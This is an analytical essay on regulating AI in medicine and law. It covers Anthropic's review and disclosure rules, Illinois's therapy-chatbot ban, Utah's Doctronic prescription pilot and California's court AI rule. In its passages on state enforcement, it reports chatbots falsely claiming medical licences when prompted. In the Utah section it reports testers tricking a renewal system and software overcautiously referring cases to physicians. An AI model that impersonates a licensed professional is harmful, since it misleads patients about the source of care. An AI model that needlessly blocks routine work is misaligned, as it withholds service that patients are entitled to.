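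Publishers have fewer duties than before. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the 2025 policy required human review and disclosure for automatically generated content published to outsiders, and that the new list omits such content. The omission fits the new approach because a news article can harm the person it describes, but it doesn't normally advise that person or decide anything about them.

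### One thousand requests for treatment

Health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Anthropic encourages insurers to use Claude for this work. Its *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* introduced a sample "skill", a reusable set of instructions, for reviewing authorisation requests.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for care that a doctor has ordered and asks Claude to recommend whether to approve each one.

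| Claude's recommendation | Requests | Must a qualified person review it? | Must the insurer disclose the use of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in full | 700 | No, where the law permits | Yes |
| Approve in part | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse | 100 | Yes | Yes |

All 1,000 recommendations are high-risk because prior-authorisation decisions are on the list for insurance. No exclusion applies as long as Claude has to judge whether each patient's records justify the care. The insurer may act on the 700 full approvals straight away because they give patients everything their doctors ordered.

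The other 300 need review. Anthropic states that a partial approval or a reduced amount is not "wholly favorable", as when a doctor orders twelve sessions of physiotherapy and the insurer approves eight. The same applies to an approval with conditions, such as an agreement to pay for a scan only if the patient has an X-ray first. If the law requires a doctor to make these decisions, the reviewer must be a doctor. At ten minutes a case, the reviews take 50 hours, compared with about 167 hours if the insurer had to review every case.

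The number of reviews required depends on what Claude recommended, not on what the insurer finally decided. Suppose 40 of the 700 patients with full approvals got them only because a reviewer overturned Claude's refusal. The insurer then needed 340 reviews. An auditor who looked only at the final letters would expect 300 and could not tell whether the insurer had done enough reviews.

Some refusals might not need review, such as when a fixed rule sends back a request that lacks a doctor's signature, because Claude makes no judgment about the patient. If Claude instead concludes that the doctor's notes are too thin to justify the scan, it is judging the patient's case, and somebody has to check that judgment.

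### The incentive to approve

The waiver rewards approval, because a refusal takes up a reviewer's time and a full approval doesn't. The reward is usually small compared with the cost of the treatment. An insurer won't approve a $2,000 scan to avoid a $30 review, although it might well approve a $25 blood test. Insurers already have a financial reason to refuse, so a small incentive to approve is probably good for patients.

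Anthropic also limits the risk to patients by waiving review of prior authorisations only for care that a clinician has ordered, so someone competent has already decided that the patient should have it. The waiver for paying insurance claims has no such condition. If Claude approves a fraudulent claim, the claimant gains and other policyholders bear the cost. Anthropic can reasonably leave this problem to insurers, since they have good reason to look for fraud and the requirements are meant to protect the people a decision affects.

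The waiver also covers granting someone a place in a healthcare programme, but it works less well when places are limited, because admitting one patient may keep another out. A reviewer who never sees approvals also can't tell whether the model is lenient with doubtful requests from one group of patients and strict with those from another, since each refusal might look correct by itself. A careful insurer would check a sample of approvals, although Anthropic doesn't require deployers to do so.

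The policy sets no deadline for review either. The insurer could answer the 700 patients within minutes, leave the other 300 waiting for weeks, and still comply.

The waiver doesn't cover loans, tenancies or jobs, so a bank needs a qualified reviewer even for a loan it approves in full. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a favourable decision in these areas can easily hurt someone. A borrower may receive a loan she can't repay, and hiring one applicant usually means rejecting the others.

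### People asking about themselves

Read literally, the requirements apply to a man who asks Claude what is causing the numbness in his fingers, even if nobody else is involved. Anthropic imposes them on "anyone who uses our products" to make a high-risk recommendation, and the medical list includes interpreting an individual's symptoms to provide a diagnosis. He would have to disclose the use of AI, although the only person to tell is himself. A qualified person would also have to review Claude's answer before it reached him, which is impossible in an ordinary chat because he reads the answer as Claude writes it.

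Anthropic is unlikely to intend its review rule to stop people from asking Claude about their own health. Its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* lists symptoms, diagnoses and medication among the information users may provide. Vaidya, who covers healthcare for TechTarget, reports that users can choose which health information to share with Claude, and describes the review rule as one for organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions a disclaimer that Claude can make mistakes and should not replace qualified medical advice, which would make little sense if people were not supposed to ask medical questions.

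Parts of the text support the narrower reading. The requirements apply when users "provide" a recommendation, and the legal entry refers to preparing documents "for them to sign or file", which suggests that the user is helping somebody else. But the 2024 version was clearer because it referred to "your business" and "your customers or end users", which plainly did not fit a man asking about his own fingers. Anthropic has since extended the rule to "anyone", which makes it harder to see that the rule is mainly meant for organisations.

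If the man instead asks Claude about a friend's blood test and forwards the answer, he is passing on advice to someone who might rely on it. OpenAI's 2026 clause wouldn't apply to him, because he isn't building or offering a tool. Anthropic's clause has no such limit and seems to require a doctor's review. Excluding private use outside any business or service would resolve both cases.

A company that sells a symptom checker built on Claude could not use that exclusion, and shouldn't be able to. A clinician must review each diagnosis before the patient sees it, so the company can instantly offer only general information. Anthropic's own app can answer the same patient without waiting for a clinician, much as ChatGPT can answer the tenant without a lawyer.

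### Drafts and recommendations

The exclusion for internal work covers drafting, research, summaries and analysis, provided that the output is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". If Claude summarises a patient's records for the insurer's doctor and only reports what they contain, the exclusion plainly applies. It is less clear whether it applies if the summary ends with "The criteria for this scan are not met." The doctor still makes the decision and the patient does not see the summary, but that sentence amounts to a reason for refusing the scan, and a busy doctor may copy it into the refusal letter.

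This uncertainty matters little for review if the doctor reads the file and decides independently, because a qualified person has then examined the case. It matters more for disclosure, since the insurer has to tell the patient about AI only if the sentence was a recommendation. It also matters if the insurer gives the summary to an unqualified clerk, who could refuse the scan based on what the insurer calls internal analysis.

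The words "ultimate" and "delivered" fit advice better than decisions. A lawyer who reads Claude's research and then writes to her client in her own words is delivering her own advice. If she instead checks a letter Claude wrote and sends it with two words changed, she is delivering Claude's advice, and the client should know that. A recruiter may never deliver Claude's ranking of candidates to anyone, but it must still count as a recommendation because the employment list explicitly includes ranking candidates.

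Colorado's rules address this more directly. Staney reports that they presume an AI output materially influenced a hiring decision if it contains "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision, unless the employer shows otherwise. Anthropic could adopt a simpler version that treats any output that scores, ranks or proposes an outcome for a particular person as a recommendation, even if only staff see it. The plain summary of the records would remain exempt, but the sentence about the criteria would not, so the patient would learn that AI played a part in the refusal.

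## AI in medicine: the Illinois therapy law and Utah's prescription pilot

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a medical recommendation before the patient gets it. Illinois is stricter about therapy and bans AI from counseling a therapist's clients, even if the therapist reads everything it writes. Utah is less strict about repeat prescriptions and has agreed to let software from Doctronic renew some of them, at first with a doctor's approval and later, if the results are good enough, without it.

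The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All parties had signed the Utah agreement by late October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft".

| | Illinois | Utah |
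|---|---|---|
| Regulated act | Services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health | Authorising a pharmacist to renew an existing prescription |
| What AI may do | Administrative and supplementary tasks for a licensed professional | Decide on renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for listed drugs |
| What AI may not do | Make therapeutic decisions, counsel clients, detect emotions | Start or change a treatment, renew a controlled substance |
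| Who is responsible | The licensed professional | Doctronic |
| What patients must learn | That the therapist uses AI and why, if it involves recording or transcribing a session | That they are dealing with AI, how the company uses their data, where to complain |
| Outside the rule | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials | Doctronic's other services, which remain under ordinary law |
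| Consequence of a breach | Up to $10,000 per violation | Loss of the state's protection from enforcement |

The Illinois Act applies to everyone who offers therapy in the state, while Utah's agreement suspends some rules for one company and one task for twelve months.

### How Illinois defines therapy

Under the Act, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping notes or finding referrals.

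The Act prohibits professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. A therapist may ask AI to draft a plan for a client's insomnia but may not let it discuss the plan with him. Therapeutic communication includes offering "reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. If a client tells a scheduling bot that he feels too low to leave the house, the bot may offer him another time, but consoling him might violate the Act.

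The ban on detecting mental states could make clients less safe. A program that searched a therapist's notes for signs of suicidal thoughts would arguably breach it, even if only the therapist saw the warning. The Act lets AI track progress in anonymised data, but a therapist can't act on a warning without knowing which client it concerns. Utah takes the opposite approach in a second refill pilot, with Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software must hand a patient over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality or signs of mania.

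The consent rule applies only when a therapist uses AI to help with sessions that she records or transcribes. She must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get his written agreement, which he can withdraw. Accepting a general terms-of-use document doesn't count. If she types her notes by hand and asks AI to tidy them up, the rule doesn't require his consent, even though the notes may contain the same confidential information.

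The Illinois law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, perhaps to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on AI. But only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, so a literal reading would bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

### Chatbots that don't call themselves therapists

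A company that advertises an AI therapist to people in Illinois clearly breaks the law. It is much less clear whether OpenAI does when a woman tells ChatGPT that she hasn't slept since her father died, and it suggests an evening routine and a breathing exercise. The advice may well improve her mental health, and the Act defines therapy as services provided to do that. But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as therapy, and the Act exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. A court would have to decide whether a conversation is "material" in the way a book is. A company may be able to offer much the same conversation as an advertised AI therapist if it avoids the word "therapy".

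Illinois has used other laws against chatbots that pose as therapists. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a multistate investigation into Character.AI, whose characters included self-described psychologists and doctors. The investigation began after a lawsuit over a child's suicide and identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, not the Attorney General, enforces the therapy Act. Consumer law lets the state challenge a deceptive claim without proving that a chat amounted to therapy.

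Illinois is one of seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, along with Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). A similar bill proposed by California Senator Steve Padilla would let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, according to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026).

California already had a narrower rule. Assembly Bill 489 bans falsely suggesting that an AI has a medical licence, but it doesn't stop AI from giving advice. The ban applies to a company's advertising as well as to the product itself, and health licensing boards enforce it.

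Checking whether a bot breaks such a rule is fairly easy. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that journalists at Spotlight PA presented symptoms to chatbots on five companion and role-playing sites. Chatbots on all five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. Pennsylvania had already sued Character.AI over the same behaviour. However, a reporter sometimes had to write the description that produced the doctor character, so a company might argue that the user had created the false doctor. The rule also does not affect the quality of the advice, so a bot that admits to being software can still miss a heart attack.

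### How a renewal works in Utah

Doctronic's patients verify their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software checks that the names match and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks patients whether the medicine works, what side effects they have, what else they take, and whether they have had the necessary tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must send the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any time.

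Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 approved drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The list in the agreement also includes apixaban, a blood thinner. The software could renew an apixaban prescription, but it may not change a treatment, so it could not halve the dose as the nurse in the hospital example wanted to do.

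The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, which contradicts the signed text. This matters because the second phase is the first in which a mistake can reach a patient unchecked. A physician who reviews every renewal the next day can still phone the patient. If the physician reviews only one in ten, most of the other patients might take the wrong medicine for up to 90 days.

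The office has since made the first phase harder to complete. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next phase, so a good record with allergy pills no longer counts toward autonomy for heart drugs. The office also removed butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) from the list.

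The pilot opened to patients in January 2026 and was still in its first phase in August, so a physician had approved every prescription renewal up to that point. The renewals without physician approval that made the pilot famous had not begun. The pilot's initial term ran until October, and continuing it required a new decision by the office.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies in its pilots must either carry insurance for malpractice claims involving AI or be able to pay those claims themselves. They may not use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

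Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and the office's answers to the public call this physician an accountable practitioner whose licensing standards are "untouched". But in the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Such a physician could still be sued for malpractice but probably would not lose her licence over the renewal.

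This protection is reasonable for a physician who never saw the case, because it would be unfair to end a career over software approving the wrong pill. But it means that patients can rely less on the name on the prescription than they would assume. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

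Illinois avoids this problem by making the therapist responsible for all interactions and outputs. A therapist can accept that responsibility because she decides when to use the software, whereas the named physician in Utah's later phases decides very little.

### The federal line between wellness and diagnosis

Utah can waive only its own rules. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The exemption covers an app that recommends a regular bedtime, but not one that tells a user she has sleep apnoea, because that is a diagnosis.

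Congress also exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and other conditions are met. Doctronic might claim this exemption while a physician approves every renewal. That claim becomes much weaker once the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, because no professional reviews them first.

The legal questions about Utah's pilots are unsettled. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes law professor Sara Gerke on a newer pilot in which Nolla Health's software prescribes acne creams. Gerke asks whether the software is a device, whether the company needed FDA permission, and whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe the creams. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically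 doesn't let AI handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, which Utah cannot guarantee.

### What the first five months measured

Doctronic's software recommended renewing the prescription in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious.

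Doctronic also reported that either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of approvals. The 91 percent figure is fairer, because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approvals that the first accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

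The choice of agreement rate can determine whether software meets a required threshold. Utah's newer pilots for first-time treatment must reach at least 95 percent agreement before physicians stop approving each case in advance. Doctronic isn't subject to that threshold, but a rate of 97 percent would meet it and 91 percent would not.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The company's physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a bad kidney test, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe for independent use. Drug Topics (2026) objects that the AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can.

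One remedy would be to give the software the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making this a condition of the pilot, but the changes the office had announced by late October don't include it. The memorandum compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison because, according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, the software may well ask more questions than a busy practice does.

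About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It rated the disagreements between the software and the physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. These findings are reassuring about the pilot as it ran then, but they are weaker evidence about the later phases, because physicians could stop every bad renewal at that stage.

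The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had raised a similar objection in April 2026. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the request. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase but not for the later phases. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

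### Patients with chatbots and doctors with wrong advice

A model's medical knowledge doesn't guarantee that the people who use it will make good decisions. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, any other source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using them did so in less than 34.5 percent, compared with about 47 percent in the control group, and were no better than that group at judging where to seek help.

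All three models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. But more medical knowledge alone would not close the gap, because the old models could already answer correctly in nearly every case. Doctronic's fixed list of questions is a sensible response because patients don't have to guess which details matter.

The results are more encouraging when AI checks a clinician's work. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to fifteen clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A tool built on GPT-4o alerted clinicians to possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the decisions. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study, which OpenAI helped run, did not show a clear improvement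 in how patients felt afterwards.

Doctors are less reliable when they have to catch the AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) randomised 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan into two groups. Both groups could consult advice from GPT-4o on six cases, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. The study is small, and real models are unlikely to be wrong in half of all cases. A newer model would make fewer errors, but doctors might also trust it more and check it less.

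Unlike these studies, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested therapy. The trial gave about half of 210 adults access to a chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. However, a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and the researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger, which an ordinary app might not do.

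### A ban, a reviewer or supervised autonomy

The case for a ban is strongest where a mistake could be fatal and no pharmacist or doctor is checking the output. A person who tells an unmonitored bot about suicidal thoughts may get a harmful reply, and Illinois has good reason to keep companies from selling that as therapy. But the state's ban also covers a service like Therabot with staff on call, which may be the only help that someone on a waiting list can get soon. It does little about general chatbots, which the same person is likely to use instead. In the Oxford study, people who used those chatbots were worse than the control group at identifying a condition. That is a reason for caution, though the scenarios didn't test emotional support.

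A better version of the Illinois law would keep the ban on unsupervised services and allow monitored ones under an agreement like Utah's. It would also let therapists use software that warns them when a client is at risk.

The Pakistani trial suggests that mandatory review, the obvious compromise, will miss some of the AI's errors if the reviewer starts from the AI's answer. The order of work might matter as much as the reviewer's licence. At Penda the clinician worked first and the software looked for mistakes, so each could catch the other's errors. A rule could similarly require the reviewer to record a decision before seeing the AI's. Utah could try this in its first phase, which would make the agreement rate much more meaningful. It would also take more of the physicians' time, which the pilot is supposed to save.

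Doctronic bases its case for autonomy on that shortage of time. It says in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that people's failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Doctronic is using these figures to support its own product, and they include people who can't afford their medicine, whom a faster renewal won't help. Doctronic also sells video visits with a physician for $39, so for some patients the alternative to an AI renewal is a short call rather than months without treatment.

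The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This is true, but it counts against AI only if the doctor would have used that chance. For a stable patient who has taken the same blood pressure pill for years, careful questions from an AI may be at least as good as a signature from a doctor who asks none. A conversation with a doctor is much more valuable when a patient's depression is deepening.

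Utah's office is sensibly less willing to test a use the more harmful a wrong answer would be and the harder it would be to undo. Renewing a familiar drug does fairly well by this standard, and an allergy pill does better than a blood thinner. Keeping the scope narrow is harder. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs. Nolla's pilot, which began nine months after Doctronic's, lets AI diagnose acne and start treatment, though only with creams and only after physicians have approved the first patients' prescriptions.

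Supervised autonomy seems justified for the safest renewals if physicians independent of the company check a random sample, with access to each patient's full record. The state should also plant errors to test whether the reviewers notice them. So far Utah has even less evidence of benefit than of safety. Its office acknowledged in the spring that it had no robust data on benefits, because most of those measurements were planned for later phases. The most useful measurement would be whether patients who used to run out of their medicine now keep taking it.

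## Turning principles into staff rules: California's courts

Illinois and Utah regulate therapists and companies from outside, but an organisation that lets its own staff use AI has to regulate itself. It often starts from principles such as fairness and transparency, which are too general for a clerk to follow. In July 2025 the Judicial Council, the policymaking body for California's courts, adopted Rule 10.430, which turned the courts' principles into instructions. Every court that lets its staff use generative AI must have a policy containing six clauses, and courts can copy wording from a model policy.

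### Invented cases and withdrawn rulings

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited them in filings. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had made up. A Los Angeles lawyer was fined $10,000 for the same mistake in autumn 2025, according to HSJ Chronicle's *California Judges Test AI Court Assistant Without Telling Litigants*. By May 2026 the researcher Damien Charlotin had documented hundreds of AI mistakes by lawyers, litigants and judges. Mihalovich and Johnson report in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that nearly 90 of these had occurred in state or federal courts in California since August 2024. These are only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so the true number is probably higher.

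Judges and their staff have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Neither ruling had gone through the usual checks. Neals had already told his staff not to use AI this way, but the rule was unwritten. He has since put it in writing.

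The council voted on California's rule just before the two withdrawals, so the withdrawals did not prompt it. The state's Chief Justice had set up an AI task force in May 2024, citing growing interest in the technology and public concern about it. By February 2025, 38 California courts used generative AI or planned to, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025).

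### Whom the rule covers

The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) gave courts until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy. The amendment applies to the superior (trial) courts, the Courts of Appeal and the state Supreme Court. "Court staff" includes contractors, volunteers and anyone else who works on a court's behalf, so it would have covered an unpaid intern like the one in New Jersey.

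The first draft of the rule, in the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), required a policy only from courts that "permit" generative AI. Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco judge, noticed that this exempted any court that had never discussed AI, even if its clerks used ChatGPT every day, because such a court neither permitted nor prohibited it. The final rule applies to any court that "does not prohibit" generative AI, so a court that has taken no position must now either adopt a policy or prohibit the technology.

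A court's mandatory policy applies when a judge uses AI to write a staff memo or plan a budget, but when the judge uses it to decide a case, the rule is Standard 10.80, which says what a judge "should" do. The rule is therefore weaker for the use that matters most to the people in court. The task force defended this choice in its report, included with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). It argued that the code of judicial ethics probably already prohibits judges from letting AI decide issues or write their opinions, and that the state's judicial ethics committees should settle the details.

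The line between the two is also unclear because the council left "adjudicative role" undefined. If a staff attorney drafts half of an order with AI and the judge drafts the other half, the attorney has to follow the court's policy while the judge only has to consider the standard. The task force acknowledged this problem but accepted it rather than make every duty optional.

### Risks instead of uses

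The Judicial Council of California's task force considered listing acceptable tools and uses, much as Anthropic lists high-risk actions, but decided against it. One commenter had proposed barring judges from using generative AI for any task that "may affect the substance of an adjudicative decision". The task force replied that this would rule out trusted legal research tools and even a grammar checker that runs on a generative model. It thought any list would cover too much in some places and too little in others, and that a rule of court would be slow to update.

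This is a good argument against a complete list, but the task force could still have written a short one. It thought it "likely uncontroversial" that judges should not ask ChatGPT to decide issues or draft an opinion for them. It could have prohibited asking AI to decide issues in a single sentence and left research tools to the general clauses. Six commenters had asked for a ban on AI in adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders, and a narrow ban would have met part of their concern.

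### Four principles as clauses

Suppose a clerk wants to use a chatbot to summarise a custody file for a judge and to write a page about name changes for the court's website. The table shows what four of the principles require of her. The records in the last column are an inference, and the rule does not require them.

| Principle | Required clause | What the clerk must do | What would show that she did it |
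|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | No confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information in a public generative AI system | Keep the custody file out of any such system | The vendor's contract, the account settings and a log of what she entered |
| Fairness | No unlawful discrimination or disparate impact; reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content | Read both drafts for bias and take it out | Her edits, and a comparison of results across many people |
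| Safety and accuracy | Reasonable steps to verify the material and correct errors | Check the summary against the file and the web page against the law | A copy that gives the source of each statement |
| Transparency | A label on any public work that consists entirely of AI output | Label the web page if she publishes it unedited | The published page beside the chatbot's draft |

The remaining clause requires staff to obey the law, court policies and professional rules when they use AI. Commenters also proposed rules on record-keeping and training, but the task force left them out because its invitation to comment had not covered them. A clerk can therefore comply fully without keeping any record that shows it.

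**Privacy.** A system is public if it lets anyone other than judges and court staff see what the court enters or use it to train AI. The draft definition also covered any "publicly available" system, which could have included ChatGPT even under a contract that kept the court's data private. The final definition is more sensible because it depends on what happens to the data. But a private account and a public one may look the same to a clerk, so someone else at the court has to read the contract and tell her which systems she may use.

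Even then, it is unclear what counts as access. Read literally, the policy would make a system public if the vendor's engineers can open conversations to investigate abuse, and many commercial services might then count as public. It is also unclear what the clerk may do with a public court filing that contains a party's address. She should probably remove the address first, because the ban covers "personal identifying" information and lists parties' addresses as an example. One of the model policy's optional clauses would settle this by keeping all filed documents out of public systems.

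The draft accuracy rule required staff to "review" AI material for errors but not to correct them. The final version requires both. The task force chose the phrase "reasonable steps" so that a court could determine whether somebody had complied, but it didn't say which steps are reasonable. For a ruling, reasonable steps should at least include opening every case the ruling cites.

The task force also removed the duty to check that material is complete, presumably because nobody can prove that a summary leaves nothing out. But if the clerk's summary omits a restraining order against one parent, the judge could make a dangerous decision even if every sentence in it is accurate. A better clause would list the facts that a custody summary must include, so that the clerk could check for them in minutes.

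Courts are stricter with the people who appear before them than with their own staff. The appellate division of Orange County Superior Court (2026) announced that it would attribute any error by an AI tool to whoever signed the filing. A lawyer there is responsible for a false citation even after checking carefully, whereas a clerk who took reasonable steps to catch one has complied with the staff rules even if she missed it.

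**Fairness.** The ban on discrimination adds little to existing law. A subcommittee of court leaders called the word "unlawfully" redundant, and the task force conceded that the ban was not strictly necessary. It kept the clause mainly to make courts aware that AI can produce discriminatory results. It also rejected a proposal that staff review their prompts for bias, because an attorney researching a discrimination case may have to type the offensive words at issue.

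The clause is hardest to comply with where it prohibits using AI to "disparately impact" a group (affect it worse than other groups). If "unlawfully" applies to this phrase too, the clerk needs to know discrimination law. If it doesn't, any difference in effect between groups, including those defined by "socioeconomic status", could be a breach. Either way, she cannot detect such an effect from one summary, because that requires comparing many, which only the court can do.

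### Labels and the AI clerk

The labeling rule changed most. The draft required a label when AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a work for the public. Twelve commenters objected to the disclosure provisions in the rule or the standard, and many asked what "substantial" meant. One asked whether a short but important passage would count. The final rule avoids the problem by requiring a label only when the work "consists entirely" of AI output. The label must describe how the court used AI and name the system.

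This rule is clear but very easy to avoid, because if the clerk changes one sentence of the web page, she no longer has to label it. The task force worried that broader labelling would make people distrust good work, for example when an attorney had only used AI to find cases. That concern is fair for research, but much less convincing when AI has proposed the outcome of somebody's case and a person has tidied the wording.

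Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside are testing software from Learned Hand that can write research memos and draft orders. The company builds on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Mihalovich and Johnson, six Los Angeles judges and their attorneys use the software mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. The Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) reports that Judge Lawrence Riff, who supervises the Los Angeles court's civil division, thinks fears that judges are using generative AI to draft orders are misplaced. The court says it tests the software on motions that judges have already decided, but its contract also allows tests on live cases. Both courts refused to say whether the people whose cases they use know about it.

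Neither court's policy requires it to tell the parties about AI use unless AI wrote the whole document. Anthropic's policy may require more disclosure because it lists recommending the outcome of a civil case as high-risk. If Claude proposed a ruling in a live case, the parties should normally learn that AI was involved. The court could reply that a tentative ruling is an internal draft, which Anthropic exempts. The Los Angeles contract also covers motions by people who have already been convicted. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to suggest the length of a sentence, so Claude may be unavailable for some of these motions unless Anthropic grants an exception.

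One Los Angeles judge feared that courts would "get stuck" on the software's first analysis. The Pakistani trial of doctors who received faulty AI advice somewhat supports this fear. A label would not prevent the problem, but the losing party would at least know to look for such errors. Santa Clara County Superior Court already requires litigants to disclose any AI-produced text in papers they submit ex parte (without the other side taking part). Courts could reasonably accept the same duty for any draft in which AI proposes an outcome.

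### How the local policies differ

Most of California's 58 superior courts have chosen to allow generative AI, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026). These courts may copy the model policy's required sections, write similar rules or adopt stricter ones.

Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) adopted its policy on the day of the deadline and kept close to the model. It added two of the optional clauses, which require staff to opt out of data collection where possible and to use strong passwords. It left out the clauses on filed documents and prior approval, so a clerk may try a new chatbot without asking anyone but must work out for herself whether it is public. In a court that adopted the approval clause, she would have to wait for permission, but someone would have read the chatbot's terms before she used it.

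Courts also differ on training. Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara require it, while Los Angeles offers it but doesn't mention it in its policy (Law360, *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). Training matters more under rules like these than under a list of banned uses, because staff have to judge what is reasonable.

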